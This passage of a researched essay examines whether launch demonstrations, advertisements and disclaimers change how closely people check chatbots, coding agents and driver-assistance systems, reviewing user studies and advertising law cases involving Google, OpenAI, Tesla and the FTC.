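A demonstration might also make full access feel normal. Developers usually don't see one another's settings, so a presenter's screen may be one of the few places where they find out what other people do. If so, videos should matter most to people who work alone, and less to someone like an engineer at Microsoft, who can see what the rest of the team is doing.

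To test any of this, researchers need to know which demonstrations a person saw, when, and how their permission settings changed afterwards. Vendors hold most of the settings data and could also record who watches the videos shown inside their own products. Researchers could start by comparing settings before and after a major launch, but launches also bring better models and less experienced customers. They should at least limit the comparison to people who already had accounts and kept using the same model.

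An experiment would be more convincing. A vendor could show every new user the same warning and one of two short introductions, chosen at random. In one, the presenter reads each request before approving it, and in the other, turns the requests off. If 20% of the first group and 22% of the second turned on full automatic approval, the vendor would need about 6,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a small number for Anthropic, whose Claude Code user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

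Since August, Anthropic has started many new users in auto mode, so they no longer have to choose whether to approve each action. The vendor would now also have to measure whether these users open the changed files before accepting them, which would better reflect what they had learned from the presenter.

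## Do chatbot launches and advertisements change how much people check?

Usage data reveal little about how closely people supervise chatbots. A user who stops checking answers may leave no trace, because a chat window has no approval step to switch off and many checks happen elsewhere, in a book or a doctor's office. Supervision of coding agents is easier to observe, since a developer who stops supervising one often leaves a trace, such as a changed permission setting. There are more laboratory experiments on chatbots, but most measure what people expect from an AI system, and only some measure whether people check it.

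### From a telescope to a biopsy report

In February 2023, Google advertised its new chatbot, Bard, with a clip in which someone asks which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries they could share with a nine-year-old. Bard said the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had taken those with another telescope in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. The news coverage probably taught many people that a chatbot can write fluently and still get facts wrong.

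In December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to hold a live spoken conversation about whatever a person drew or held up to the camera. Google later told Bloomberg that it had made the video using still frames and typed prompts. The editing exaggerated what Gemini could do, but viewers learned little from the video about when to check its answers.

Google's advertisement for the 2025 Super Bowl showed a Wisconsin cheese seller using Gemini to write a product description. According to the description, Gouda accounts for 50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption, which is far too high. When a blogger objected, a Google executive replied that the number came from the web and that users could always check Gemini's references. Google then removed the number. Small print in the advertisement correctly described Gemini's text as a creative writing aid that was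 not intended to be factual, but the story showed a shopkeeper using the text in his business.

OpenAI chose a more serious example for the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman introduced Carolina Millon, a cancer patient whose husband works at OpenAI. She had used ChatGPT to explain her biopsy results in plain language and to help her decide about radiation treatment. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional, and Millon had not used it as a replacement, since she was also seeing doctors. But her doctors disagreed about the radiation, and a patient has no simple way to check ChatGPT's answer to a question like that.

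In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and again described it in writing as a support for medical care rather than a replacement. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said that while she was in hospital, ChatGPT had warned her that an antibiotic could bring back a serious infection from her past. She raised this with the doctor, who agreed. Checking the chatbot's answer with a professional before acting on it is a good habit, but people may still remember the story mainly as one in which the chatbot was right and the hospital was wrong.

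Riddle (2026) reported in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that other technology companies have also released health products. By OpenAI's count, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Most of them have probably never watched a launch event, so launches are unlikely to be the main reason people ask chatbots medical questions.

### Executives who trust it and executives who don't

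Altman was more cautious when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent could browse the web and act on a user's behalf, and OpenAI's staff demonstrated it by using it to prepare for a wedding. On the same day, Altman posted that he would describe it to his own family as "cutting edge and experimental". He advised against using it for high-stakes tasks or with a lot of personal information. As an example of a risky request, he described giving the agent access to one's email and telling it to deal with everything without asking questions. This example is more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes, because users learn which request to avoid.

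Altman has been less consistent about his own use of ChatGPT. On OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, he said he had used it constantly in the first weeks after his son's birth and did not know how he would have managed without it. In the same conversation, he found it interesting that people trusted ChatGPT so much, given that AI makes things up. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said. In November 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC that people should not "blindly trust" the output of AI tools.

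New parents who heard the podcast learned what Altman does and what he thinks others should do. To copy him safely, they would also need to know which answers he checks with a paediatrician. A question about a fever needs more checking than one about when babies usually crawl, but his remark about constant use applies equally to both.

### The notice under the text box

ChatGPT displays a standing notice below the text box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. The researchers then presented an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed it to ChatGPT and let the student switch. Students randomly assigned to see a prominent copy of the notice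 switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the others.

The study's title is more definite than its result. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of students switch without the notice, between about 8% and 32% would switch with it, so the notice could have considerably reduced or increased switching. Kıyak and colleagues also point out that the students gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research. This left less room for a warning to reduce their reliance on it.

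Two other features of the experiment limit what we can learn from it about checking. The cases were ambiguous by design, so the chatbot's advice contained no clear error to catch. The experiment also measured whether students changed their minds, which they could decide without looking anything up. The notice may have made students think harder. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned students explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the unwarned students, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059).

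*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this trial along with 17 other studies. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and acting on it. By their classification, all 18 studies examined whether people acted on the AI's answer, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. Many conclusions about whether people "verify" a chatbot's answers are therefore inferences from their final decisions.

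General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. In one study, a source-focused intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. Changes that made checking easier worked better. When answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, people relied less on the wrong ones. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

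More specific warnings also look promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people learned where an AI system tends to fail and then caught more of its errors in three kinds of task. Altman's example of the overnight email request was a warning of this kind, but readers could not tell from Google's small print about cheese which of Gemini's claims to look up.

Because the notices are weak, launches and advertisements could influence how much people check, but weak notices are not evidence that this happens. A person may ignore the notice under the text box, forget the launch video, and decide whether to check based on how much time they have.

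### The disclaimers that left the answers

Chatbots used to include more warnings in their answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and early 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer was no substitute for professional advice, but did not count suggestions to see a doctor.

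The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can also do serious harm. The later decline therefore made almost no difference to patients who asked about mixing two drugs.

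Sharma and colleagues also gave the models 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure does not match their own results for each model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The other three models from 2025 included almost none, so the average for all four was about 10%, or about half the 2023 rate.

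The researchers queried the models through the developer API, so their counts leave out the standing notice in the ChatGPT app. A person who asked ChatGPT about a lump in 2025 still saw that general notice below the text box, but probably no disclaimer in the answer. A disclaimer in the answer was better placed, because it appeared where the person was reading and only when the question was medical. The researchers did not measure whether such disclaimers made people more likely to check.

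There is a case for using fewer disclaimers. Among the models that analysed images, the more accurate ones included fewer of them (r = −0.64), and people have less reason to check a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. Sharma and colleagues still want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. But if chatbot users are like developers who stop reading permission prompts, they will soon skip a sentence that appears every time. A warning that appeared only with the riskier answers would be easier to notice. The models already did this to some extent, attaching disclaimers to high-risk images significantly more often than to low-risk ones.

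The decline of disclaimers also makes it harder to measure the effect of launches from trends over time. Between 2022 and 2025, chatbots became more accurate, companies began to promote them for health, and warnings in their answers became rare. If people checked medical answers less in 2025 than in 2022, any of these changes could be responsible.

### The same system with a different description

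Experiments can separate a system's reputation from its quality by giving everyone the same system but describing it differently to different groups. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, did this with a chatbot for mental health support. They randomly assigned 310 people to be told that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it would try to deceive them. Each person talked to it for about half an hour. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

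MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who were told a chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those told it had no motives and only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People who had heard the caring description also rated the chatbot better at giving mental health advice. The descriptions made more difference with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so the system's own abilities mattered too.

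The descriptions affected behaviour as well as opinions. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, it replied more warmly, and the conversation became more positive as it went on. The opposite happened with the manipulative description. A company's description of its chatbot could therefore influence the conversations that users later treat as independent evidence about it. However, the experiment did not measure whether anyone checked the chatbot's advice, and participants read a statement rather than watching a demonstration.

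In medicine, a placebo is a treatment that helps only because the patient expects it to. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch et al., 2022) tested for a similar effect with an AI system that did not exist. In the second experiment, 75 people solved two sets of 40 word puzzles. For one set, the researchers told them that an AI was tracking their face and heart rate through the webcam and adjusting the difficulty to suit them. The difficulty was not adjusted in either set.

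People expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the supposed AI and 21 without it, a small to moderate difference (d = 0.32, where d measures the gap in standard deviations). They actually solved about 24 in both cases (d = 0.02). After finishing, they still believed they had done better with the AI. Forty puzzles were not enough for them to notice that it had done nothing, partly because they had no easy way to compare their two scores.

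An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 255 people, had more mixed results. Expectations rose significantly when people were told that a simple system would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers (r = 0.24), but not when they were told that a more impressive AI would monitor their faces and heart rates. Each person was told which of the three versions they would get and judged only that one, so the result may differ when people can compare them.

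In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower people's expectations of an AI system. They told some of their 64 participants that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and told the others that it worsened performance, increased stress and was unreliable. Participants had to recognise letters that flashed on a screen, once with the AI supposedly switched on and once with it off, but there was no AI. On average, they credited themselves with about 142 correct answers out of 200 with the supposed AI and 130 without it (d = 0.53), and the negative description made no reliable difference.

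In a follow-up with 90 people online, everyone read the negative description, but one group had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This group was less optimistic, rating their expected performance with the AI at 4.59 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference, compared with 5.11 for the other group. They also expected almost no gain in correct answers, while the other group expected about 20 more. So a negative description can lower expectations somewhat if people have to take it in, but few people who see the line under ChatGPT's text box have to show that they understood it.

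Higher expectations did not make people careless in these experiments. Kloft and colleagues found that participants responded about 7 milliseconds faster, and slightly more accurately, when they thought the AI was on. But the supposed AI only set the pace of the task and never offered an answer, so participants had nothing to accept without checking. Also, only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the system. The placebo experiments provide good evidence that people expect AI to help them, but almost none about whether they would check its output.

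### Watching an AI succeed or fail

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) studied a situation closer to watching a launch. Its 1,485 American participants each watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. One of the two systems, chosen at random, performed well, and the other failed. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or claimed that 50 is more than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The car either drove safely through a city or appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crosswalk.

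After each video, participants rated their trust and distrust on scales from 1 to 7 and the risk of the situation from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings.

| Video | Trust | Distrust | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers correctly | 4.57 | 2.31 | 8 |
| Chatbot answers incorrectly | 2.00 | 4.81 | 46 |
| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 | 39 |
| Car seems not to stop for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 | 89 |

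The system's success or failure accounted for 45% of the variation in trust (η² = .45), and researchers usually call anything above 14% a large effect. The type of system, chatbot or car, accounted for less than 1%. A short video can therefore change what people say about an AI system immediately afterwards.

We can't tell from the experiment how much a successful video increases trust, because nobody rated the systems without first watching a video. Even after a flawless performance, trust was only slightly above the middle of the scale, so the failures may have lowered trust more than the successes raised it. Scharowski and colleagues also designed the experiment to test a questionnaire, and they chose failures that nobody could miss. But Google missed Bard's error about the telescope. Viewers who knew no more astronomy than the advertisement's makers would have counted the answer as correct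 and perhaps trusted Bard more.

Scharowski and colleagues found that trust and distrust are related but separate, so a person can have a good deal of both. They give the example of someone who has seen a chatbot write excellent poems and then relies on it for scientific references, a task it does badly. Launch events encourage this mistake because companies pick tasks that their product does well. Viewers would need to see the chatbot attempt both tasks to know that they should trust it with poems but keep checking its references.

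Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to watch a real chatbot launch or advertisement and then recorded how often they checked the chatbot's answers. This is the largest gap in the research. In the AAA Foundation's driving experiment, researchers recorded behaviour after different demonstrations. Scharowski and colleagues used videos but measured only opinions, while Kıyak and colleagues measured decisions but varied a written notice. To test whether a demonstration changes how much people check, a researcher could show them either Simo's hospital story or the same story without the part where she speaks to the doctor. A week later, participants would ask a chatbot about a medicine, receive an answer with a planted error, and have the chance to check it against a reliable source.

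### Doubt is not the same as checking

If launches only raised trust, they would affect checking less than critics fear, because trust and checking are only loosely connected. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who made charts with ChatGPT, eight participants expressed doubts about its output. One said that it could get "pretty big things wrong" and misrepresent data. Participants still rarely verified the output, and ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 charts that the researchers considered unusable or less usable as a problem.

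People who check a chatbot's answers may not check them well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool. But participants with high trust preferred to question the chatbot further rather than open outside sources, which meant checking the chatbot against itself. The chatbot's answer also influenced how participants with low trust checked. Opening more outside web pages did not predict more accurate answers. A company that counted clicks on sources after a launch could therefore tell whether people had tried to check, but not whether they had reached accurate answers.

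Checking sources can help people catch a chatbot's mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help. They gave the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. In one case, ChatGPT used the wrong size for a Go board, and a participant who had first accepted its answer found the mistake by looking at a source. Participants checked sources 30 times in all and ended up agreeing with a wrong answer in only four of those cases. People who check may also be more careful in other ways, so these numbers don't prove that the sources made the difference.

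In the first part of the study, ChatGPT supplied sources on only 17 of 48 occasions, and participants rarely asked for them, so whether they had a source to check depended largely on whether ChatGPT offered one. Someone who has watched a presenter ask a chatbot for its sources might learn to do the same. A demonstration is more likely to teach a specific action like this than a general attitude of caution.

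The best evidence that trust affects behaviour comes from Srinivasan and Thomason, who found that doctors accepted more of an assistant's wrong diagnoses when they trusted it more. The doctors rated their trust after every case, and the researchers compared each rating with what the doctor did on the next case. The researchers did not assign the levels of trust at random, so something else, such as tiredness or a run of difficult cases, could have affected both trust and behaviour. The doctors also developed their trust by working with the assistant and learning the correct diagnosis each time, rather than by watching someone else use it.

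In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason had the assistant give reasons why its recommendation might be wrong when the user's trust was high, and reasons in favour when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but did not help people who trusted the assistant too little. A chatbot that adjusted its explanations to the user's trust could correct some of the overconfidence that a launch had created, although the researchers found it hard to estimate a person's trust without asking.

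### Why everyday use may drown out a launch

A launch video lasts a few minutes, while a person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day receives about 300 answers in a month. Each answer gives the person some evidence of how well the chatbot handles their own questions, which a presenter's examples can't do. If the answers seem good, the person will probably check them less, even if they never saw the launch. A few embarrassing mistakes could outweigh any advertisement.

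Much of that experience is misleading, however, because users often don't find out when an answer was wrong. Suppose one answer in 50 contains an error and the user notices one error in ten. After a month and 300 answers, the user will have received about six wrong answers but has about a 55% chance of having noticed none of them (0.998^300 ≈ 0.55). More than half of such users would conclude from their experience that the chatbot doesn't make mistakes.

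Even when people evaluate every output, their impressions of an AI system can drift. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback*, had people give feedback to AI systems whose accuracy never changed. Participants thought the system was getting worse when the task was to find objects in photographs, but better when it was to identify the topic of a text, which is more a matter of opinion. Most questions people ask a chatbot are more like the second task, so users may grow more confident in it even if it doesn't improve and its maker does nothing to encourage them.

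Everyday use could also preserve the effect of a launch. In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people who expected a caring chatbot treated it in a way that made it seem more caring. Similarly, a person who expects a chatbot to be right may ask fewer follow-up questions, find fewer mistakes and trust it even more.

The people most open to influence are probably those who try a chatbot for something new after a launch. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes every day for two years has a fair idea of how good its recipes are, but not of how well it reads a biopsy report. If Millon's story persuades them to upload their own report, they can't judge from their experience with recipes how carefully to check ChatGPT's answer, and they may not learn for months whether it was right.

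When a patient tells a launch audience how ChatGPT helped her, her success is also a poor guide to how other patients will do. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading chatbots to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and where to seek care. The participants did worse than the chatbots did alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources. The models in that study are now out of date, but a better model does not ensure that a worried patient will describe the right symptoms or understand the reply, as the patient at the launch had already done.

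## When does a demonstration become unlawful?

The leading American case on product demonstrations, *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965), concerned three one-minute television commercials for Rapid Shave, a shaving cream. Colgate-Palmolive's advertising agency made them to convince viewers that the cream could soften even sandpaper. In each commercial, someone put the cream on what looked like sandpaper and immediately shaved it clean, but the surface was really plexiglass covered in sand. Chief Justice Warren noted that real sandpaper had to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved, and that on television it would have looked like plain coloured paper.

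### Why a true claim did not excuse a false showing

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Colgate no longer disputed that it had misled viewers about the soaking time. The justices considered whether the company could show viewers plexiglass in place of sandpaper without telling them, even if Rapid Shave really could shave sandpaper as quickly as the commercial showed and the company had confirmed it in an honest test.

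Colgate argued that it could, because buyers care whether a product works, not how an advertiser films it. The Court disagreed. It accepted the view of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, that the commercials made three claims: Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, an experiment had confirmed this, and viewers were watching that experiment themselves. The third claim was false even if the other two were true. Some buyers want proof beyond the seller's word, and Colgate had only pretended to give it. Warren compared this to inventing a testimonial from a respected source, which deceives buyers even if the product deserves the praise.

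The ruling allows props. An advertiser may film happy actors eating mashed potato that looks like ice cream, as long as the commercial does not invite viewers to judge the ice cream's texture and colour from the potato.

A company that sells a coding agent would probably break the same rule if it presented a video as proof that the agent could build a website alone when an engineer had corrected the agent's mistakes off camera. The video would be deceptive even if the agent could have built the site without help. Cutting out the waiting time is less of a problem if the presenter says so, as Friel did when he told viewers that his Codex task had taken about 12 hours.

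Selective footage is harder to challenge than staged footage. The FTC's order against Colgate covered undisclosed props and mock-ups, and a video of a real success chosen from five attempts contains neither. A regulator would have to argue that the clip implied the product usually performs that well. The ruling does not help a regulator if the video shows an agent working unsupervised and it really did, because the demonstration is real.

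### How regulators have treated AI demonstrations

Google made its December 2023 Gemini video from still frames and typed prompts, which raised a question much like the one about the sandpaper. Google disclosed some of the editing. The video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout", and viewers who expanded the description could read that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. A link led to a blog post about how Google made the video.

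The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's self-regulator, investigated whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to spoken and video prompts, and how quickly. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that Google agreed to remove the video from search results and to show it only alongside the blog post. NAD was not concerned that people who saw the two together would be misled, and it closed the case without further analysis.

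The case ended without a ruling, so other companies can learn only a little from it. Kelley Drye's lawyers think advertisers should at least disclose important edits clearly, but they describe their reading of NAD's thinking as an educated guess. NAD looked only at how well the video represented Gemini, not at whether viewers would learn to accept Gemini's answers without checking them.

The FTC has acted against AI companies over claims about their products. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. In 2025 it objected to Workado's claim that its software could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy, when it had been only 53% accurate in testing. A company that makes the same claims in a video needs the same evidence for them, although neither case was about a demonstration.

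### When can fine print correct an impression?

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC considers an advertisement as a whole and asks whether it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably. Fine print can therefore matter if people are likely to notice and understand it. It can add a condition that viewers would not have guessed, such as the need for a subscription, but it usually cannot make an advertisement lawful if the main message is false.

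Two packaging rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allow a company to use fine print to clarify an ambiguous message but not to contradict a clear one. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), a package of toddler snacks showed fruits that the snacks did not contain. The court held that reasonable shoppers should not have to read the ingredients on the side of the box to correct a misleading picture on the front. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the words "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo bottle could have meant several things, so the court allowed the back label to clarify the meaning.

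By that standard, Tesla's footnote has a reasonable chance of keeping the story of 93-year-old Lois lawful, since a woman who can "drive herself" to appointments might well be supervising the car. The same footnote would be much less likely to protect the 2016 video, which told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A court could decide either way on a clip of hands-free driving without commentary.

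A disclaimer also has to address the specific point that might mislead people. In the California class action over Tesla's promises, Tesla noted that its website had made self-driving subject to "validation and regulatory approval". Judge Rita Lin answered that a buyer could believe this and still believe the car already had the necessary hardware, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*. The buyers were complaining about that hardware, but the disclaimer only warned them of a delay.

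Under these rules, a disclaimer does not have to change what people do. A notice can be prominent and clear enough to satisfy a court but still have little effect, as may have been true of the ChatGPT notice for the medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' study.

### What the rules for driver assistance cover

Governments have intervened more in the marketing of driver assistance than in the marketing of coding agents or chatbots. Most of their measures concern the wording used. The table shows what each measure covers.

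| Measure | Product names | Claims about ability | Conduct shown on film |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's decision against Tesla, 2025 | Yes | Yes, a sentence on Tesla's website | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, once ministers list the restricted terms | Yes | Only if it could confuse people about whether the car drives itself |
| China's advertising limits, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not directly |
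| Germany's objection to Tesla, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a sentence about trips that required no action from the person in the driver's seat. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations*, 2023). An administrative judge rejected Tesla's defense and found that its naming continued "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026).

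The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars. In December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the sales licence (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name of its other system, Full Self-Driving. It then avoided any suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla objects to being called a false advertiser and has sued to reverse the decision (Electrek, *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*).

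The DMV based its accusations on written marketing, mainly from Tesla's website, and did not mention any video in its summaries of the case. Tesla could therefore comply without changing its videos.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. Under the first, ministers can reserve certain words and symbols for vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. They were still consulting on the list in 2025. The second offence covers business communications likely to confuse drivers about whether a vehicle can travel autonomously. It comes closest to covering a demonstration, because a video can confuse drivers as easily as a sentence can. But a presenter who said the car needed supervision and then ignored the road might not confuse anyone about what the car could do.

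In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate the abilities of driver assistance and to stop advertising it with terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving". A few weeks earlier, three people had died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. Tesla has sold its system in China under several names, including "Full Self-driving Capability" and "FSD Intelligent Assisted Driving". In May 2026 it adopted "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD 'Tesla Assisted Driving' in China* (2026).

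In one of the earlier name changes, Tesla confirmed that the packages worked exactly as before, ArenaEV reported. A change like that could help researchers separate the effect of a name from the effect of demonstrations. If drivers supervised the same software more closely after the change, and Tesla's videos stayed the same, the new name would be the most likely reason.

German authorities have objected to Tesla's names for a decade. In October 2016, the transport regulator asked the company to stop using "Autopilot" in advertisements (DW, *Germany to Tesla*, 2016). A German competition watchdog also went to court to ban the name, but Tesla reportedly won (Loveday, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*, 2022).

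The German government had more leverage in 2026, because Tesla wanted approval to sell Full Self-Driving across Europe. The transport minister, Steffen Bilger, considered the name misleading because the software does not do all the driving. After he spoke to Tesla in September, the company proposed "Tesla Assisted Driving", and Bilger promised to support its approval in the European Union under that name, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉将欧洲FSD更名为Tesla Assisted Driving 此前遭德国交通部反对* (2026).

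So Tesla gave up the name in a negotiation, without any court or regulator ruling that it was unlawful. A government deciding whether to approve a system could use the same kind of leverage over demonstrations, by asking the manufacturer to show drivers watching the road in its advertisements. The manufacturer would have a strong commercial reason to agree.

### Exaggeration, predictions and reliance

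Companies accused of misleading advertising often reply that nobody would have taken their claims literally. American courts call exaggerated claims "puffery", which is lawful if it is too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on, such as a boast that a car is the best ever made. In the California class action, Tesla cited a handful of customers who had taken its statement about hardware as puffery. This did not persuade Judge Lin, because the legal test is how a reasonable buyer would take the statement, not how a few particular customers did.

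Footage is often harder than a slogan to dismiss as puffery because it can show a product doing something specific, such as a car crossing a busy intersection while its driver looks elsewhere. Other images, such as those of Lois smiling at the beach, contain no claim that anyone could test.

A second common defence is that a statement was only a prediction, and judges handled Musk's predictions differently in two cases in 2025. One was *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), the lawsuit over the death of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, which Tesla later settled. Judge Vince Chhabria acknowledged that a prediction normally cannot be the basis of a fraud claim. But he made an exception for speakers who present themselves as experts and whose listeners have good reason to defer to them, and he thought Musk could fit this description.

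Chhabria also listed Tesla's video among the present-tense statements that could support a claim. Mendoza's car was from 2014, two years before those statements. But Tesla could update the car's software remotely, so an owner might reasonably have thought the statements applied to his car too.

In the other case, investors accused Tesla and Musk of misleading them about the technology between 2019 and 2023. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). The court found that at least four of the eight predictions at issue were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk did not honestly believe them. The investors also failed to show a strong inference of fraudulent intent or extreme recklessness, which American securities law requires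 at the outset of a lawsuit. The decision sets no precedent, and in January 2026 the judges declined to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

Tesla's warnings helped it in the investors' case. Tesla had written that the technology required "a fully attentive driver", so the judges understood Musk's safety claims to mean that a driver with the technology was safer than a driver without it. They did not take his description of the system as "capable of zero intervention drives" as a claim of full autonomy, partly because he had said he still had to intervene. The judges' reading is fair given the whole record, but someone who saw only a short clip of an uneventful drive would have had much less context. A warning can therefore protect a company in court even if it has no effect on how people drive.

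The third defence, that nobody has proved the customer relied on the statement, is the hardest to overcome when the complaint is about a demonstration. In *Mendoza*, the family had identified only the name "Autopilot" as something the driver relied on. Under California law, plaintiffs sometimes don't have to name particular advertisements if a long campaign repeated a single misleading message, but Chhabria doubted that Tesla's campaign had done this. In 2016 Musk said that Autopilot was probably better than a human driver, while in 2020 he said that Tesla's statistics showed it was safer to drive with it than without it. The first could be false and the second true, and the technology had changed in between. To use the video or any of Musk's statements at trial, the family would have needed evidence that Mendoza relied on it specifically.

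The class action ran into a similar problem in October 2026. Judge Lin had let the buyers sue as a group, partly because she thought videos of the cars driving themselves had reinforced the message on Tesla's website. A Ninth Circuit panel threw out her order because too much depended on what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The panel did not decide whether Tesla's statements were false, and the lawsuit continues.

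The FTC needs to show only that an advertisement was likely to mislead reasonable people about something important, and does not have to find a customer who relied on it. Under its 1983 policy, a false impression is important enough if it is likely to affect a person's "choice of or conduct regarding a product". That covers how closely people supervise a product as well as whether they buy it. The FTC could therefore act against a deceptive video even if its only likely effect was that existing owners paid less attention to the road.

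### The truthful clip of someone not checking

All of these rules against deception require a false or misleading impression. In the video described earlier, a bookkeeper went out for coffee while an AI agent paid her invoices. The company told users to check each payment, made no false claim about the agent and faked no proof. Even if the video is genuine and unedited, customers may learn from it that people who use the agent don't check its payments.

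A regulator could argue that the video falsely implies that leaving the agent alone is safe. The argument might succeed if the agent often made mistakes. It would be much harder to make if the agent paid 9,999 out of 10,000 invoices correctly, because the impression that it nearly always works would be true. Whether a customer should still check depends on how much a wrong payment would cost, and an advertiser doesn't mislead anyone about the product by showing a person who accepts that risk.

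Musk's repost about Larry, the 98-year-old who no longer checked intersections, raises the same difficulty. Larry really had stopped checking, and the car did cross them. A regulator could call the post misleading if it implied that all Tesla drivers could safely do the same, but Musk added only a heart and made no explicit claim about other drivers.

In the United States, the FTC can also act against practices that involve no false claim if they are *unfair*, meaning that they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. In 1999 it used this power against Beck's over a television commercial that showed young people drinking beer on a sailing boat, some of them in precarious positions at the bow and without life jackets. The complaint was about what the people in the commercial were doing, not the beer. Beck's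 settled and agreed not to show such scenes again, so no court decided whether the FTC was right.

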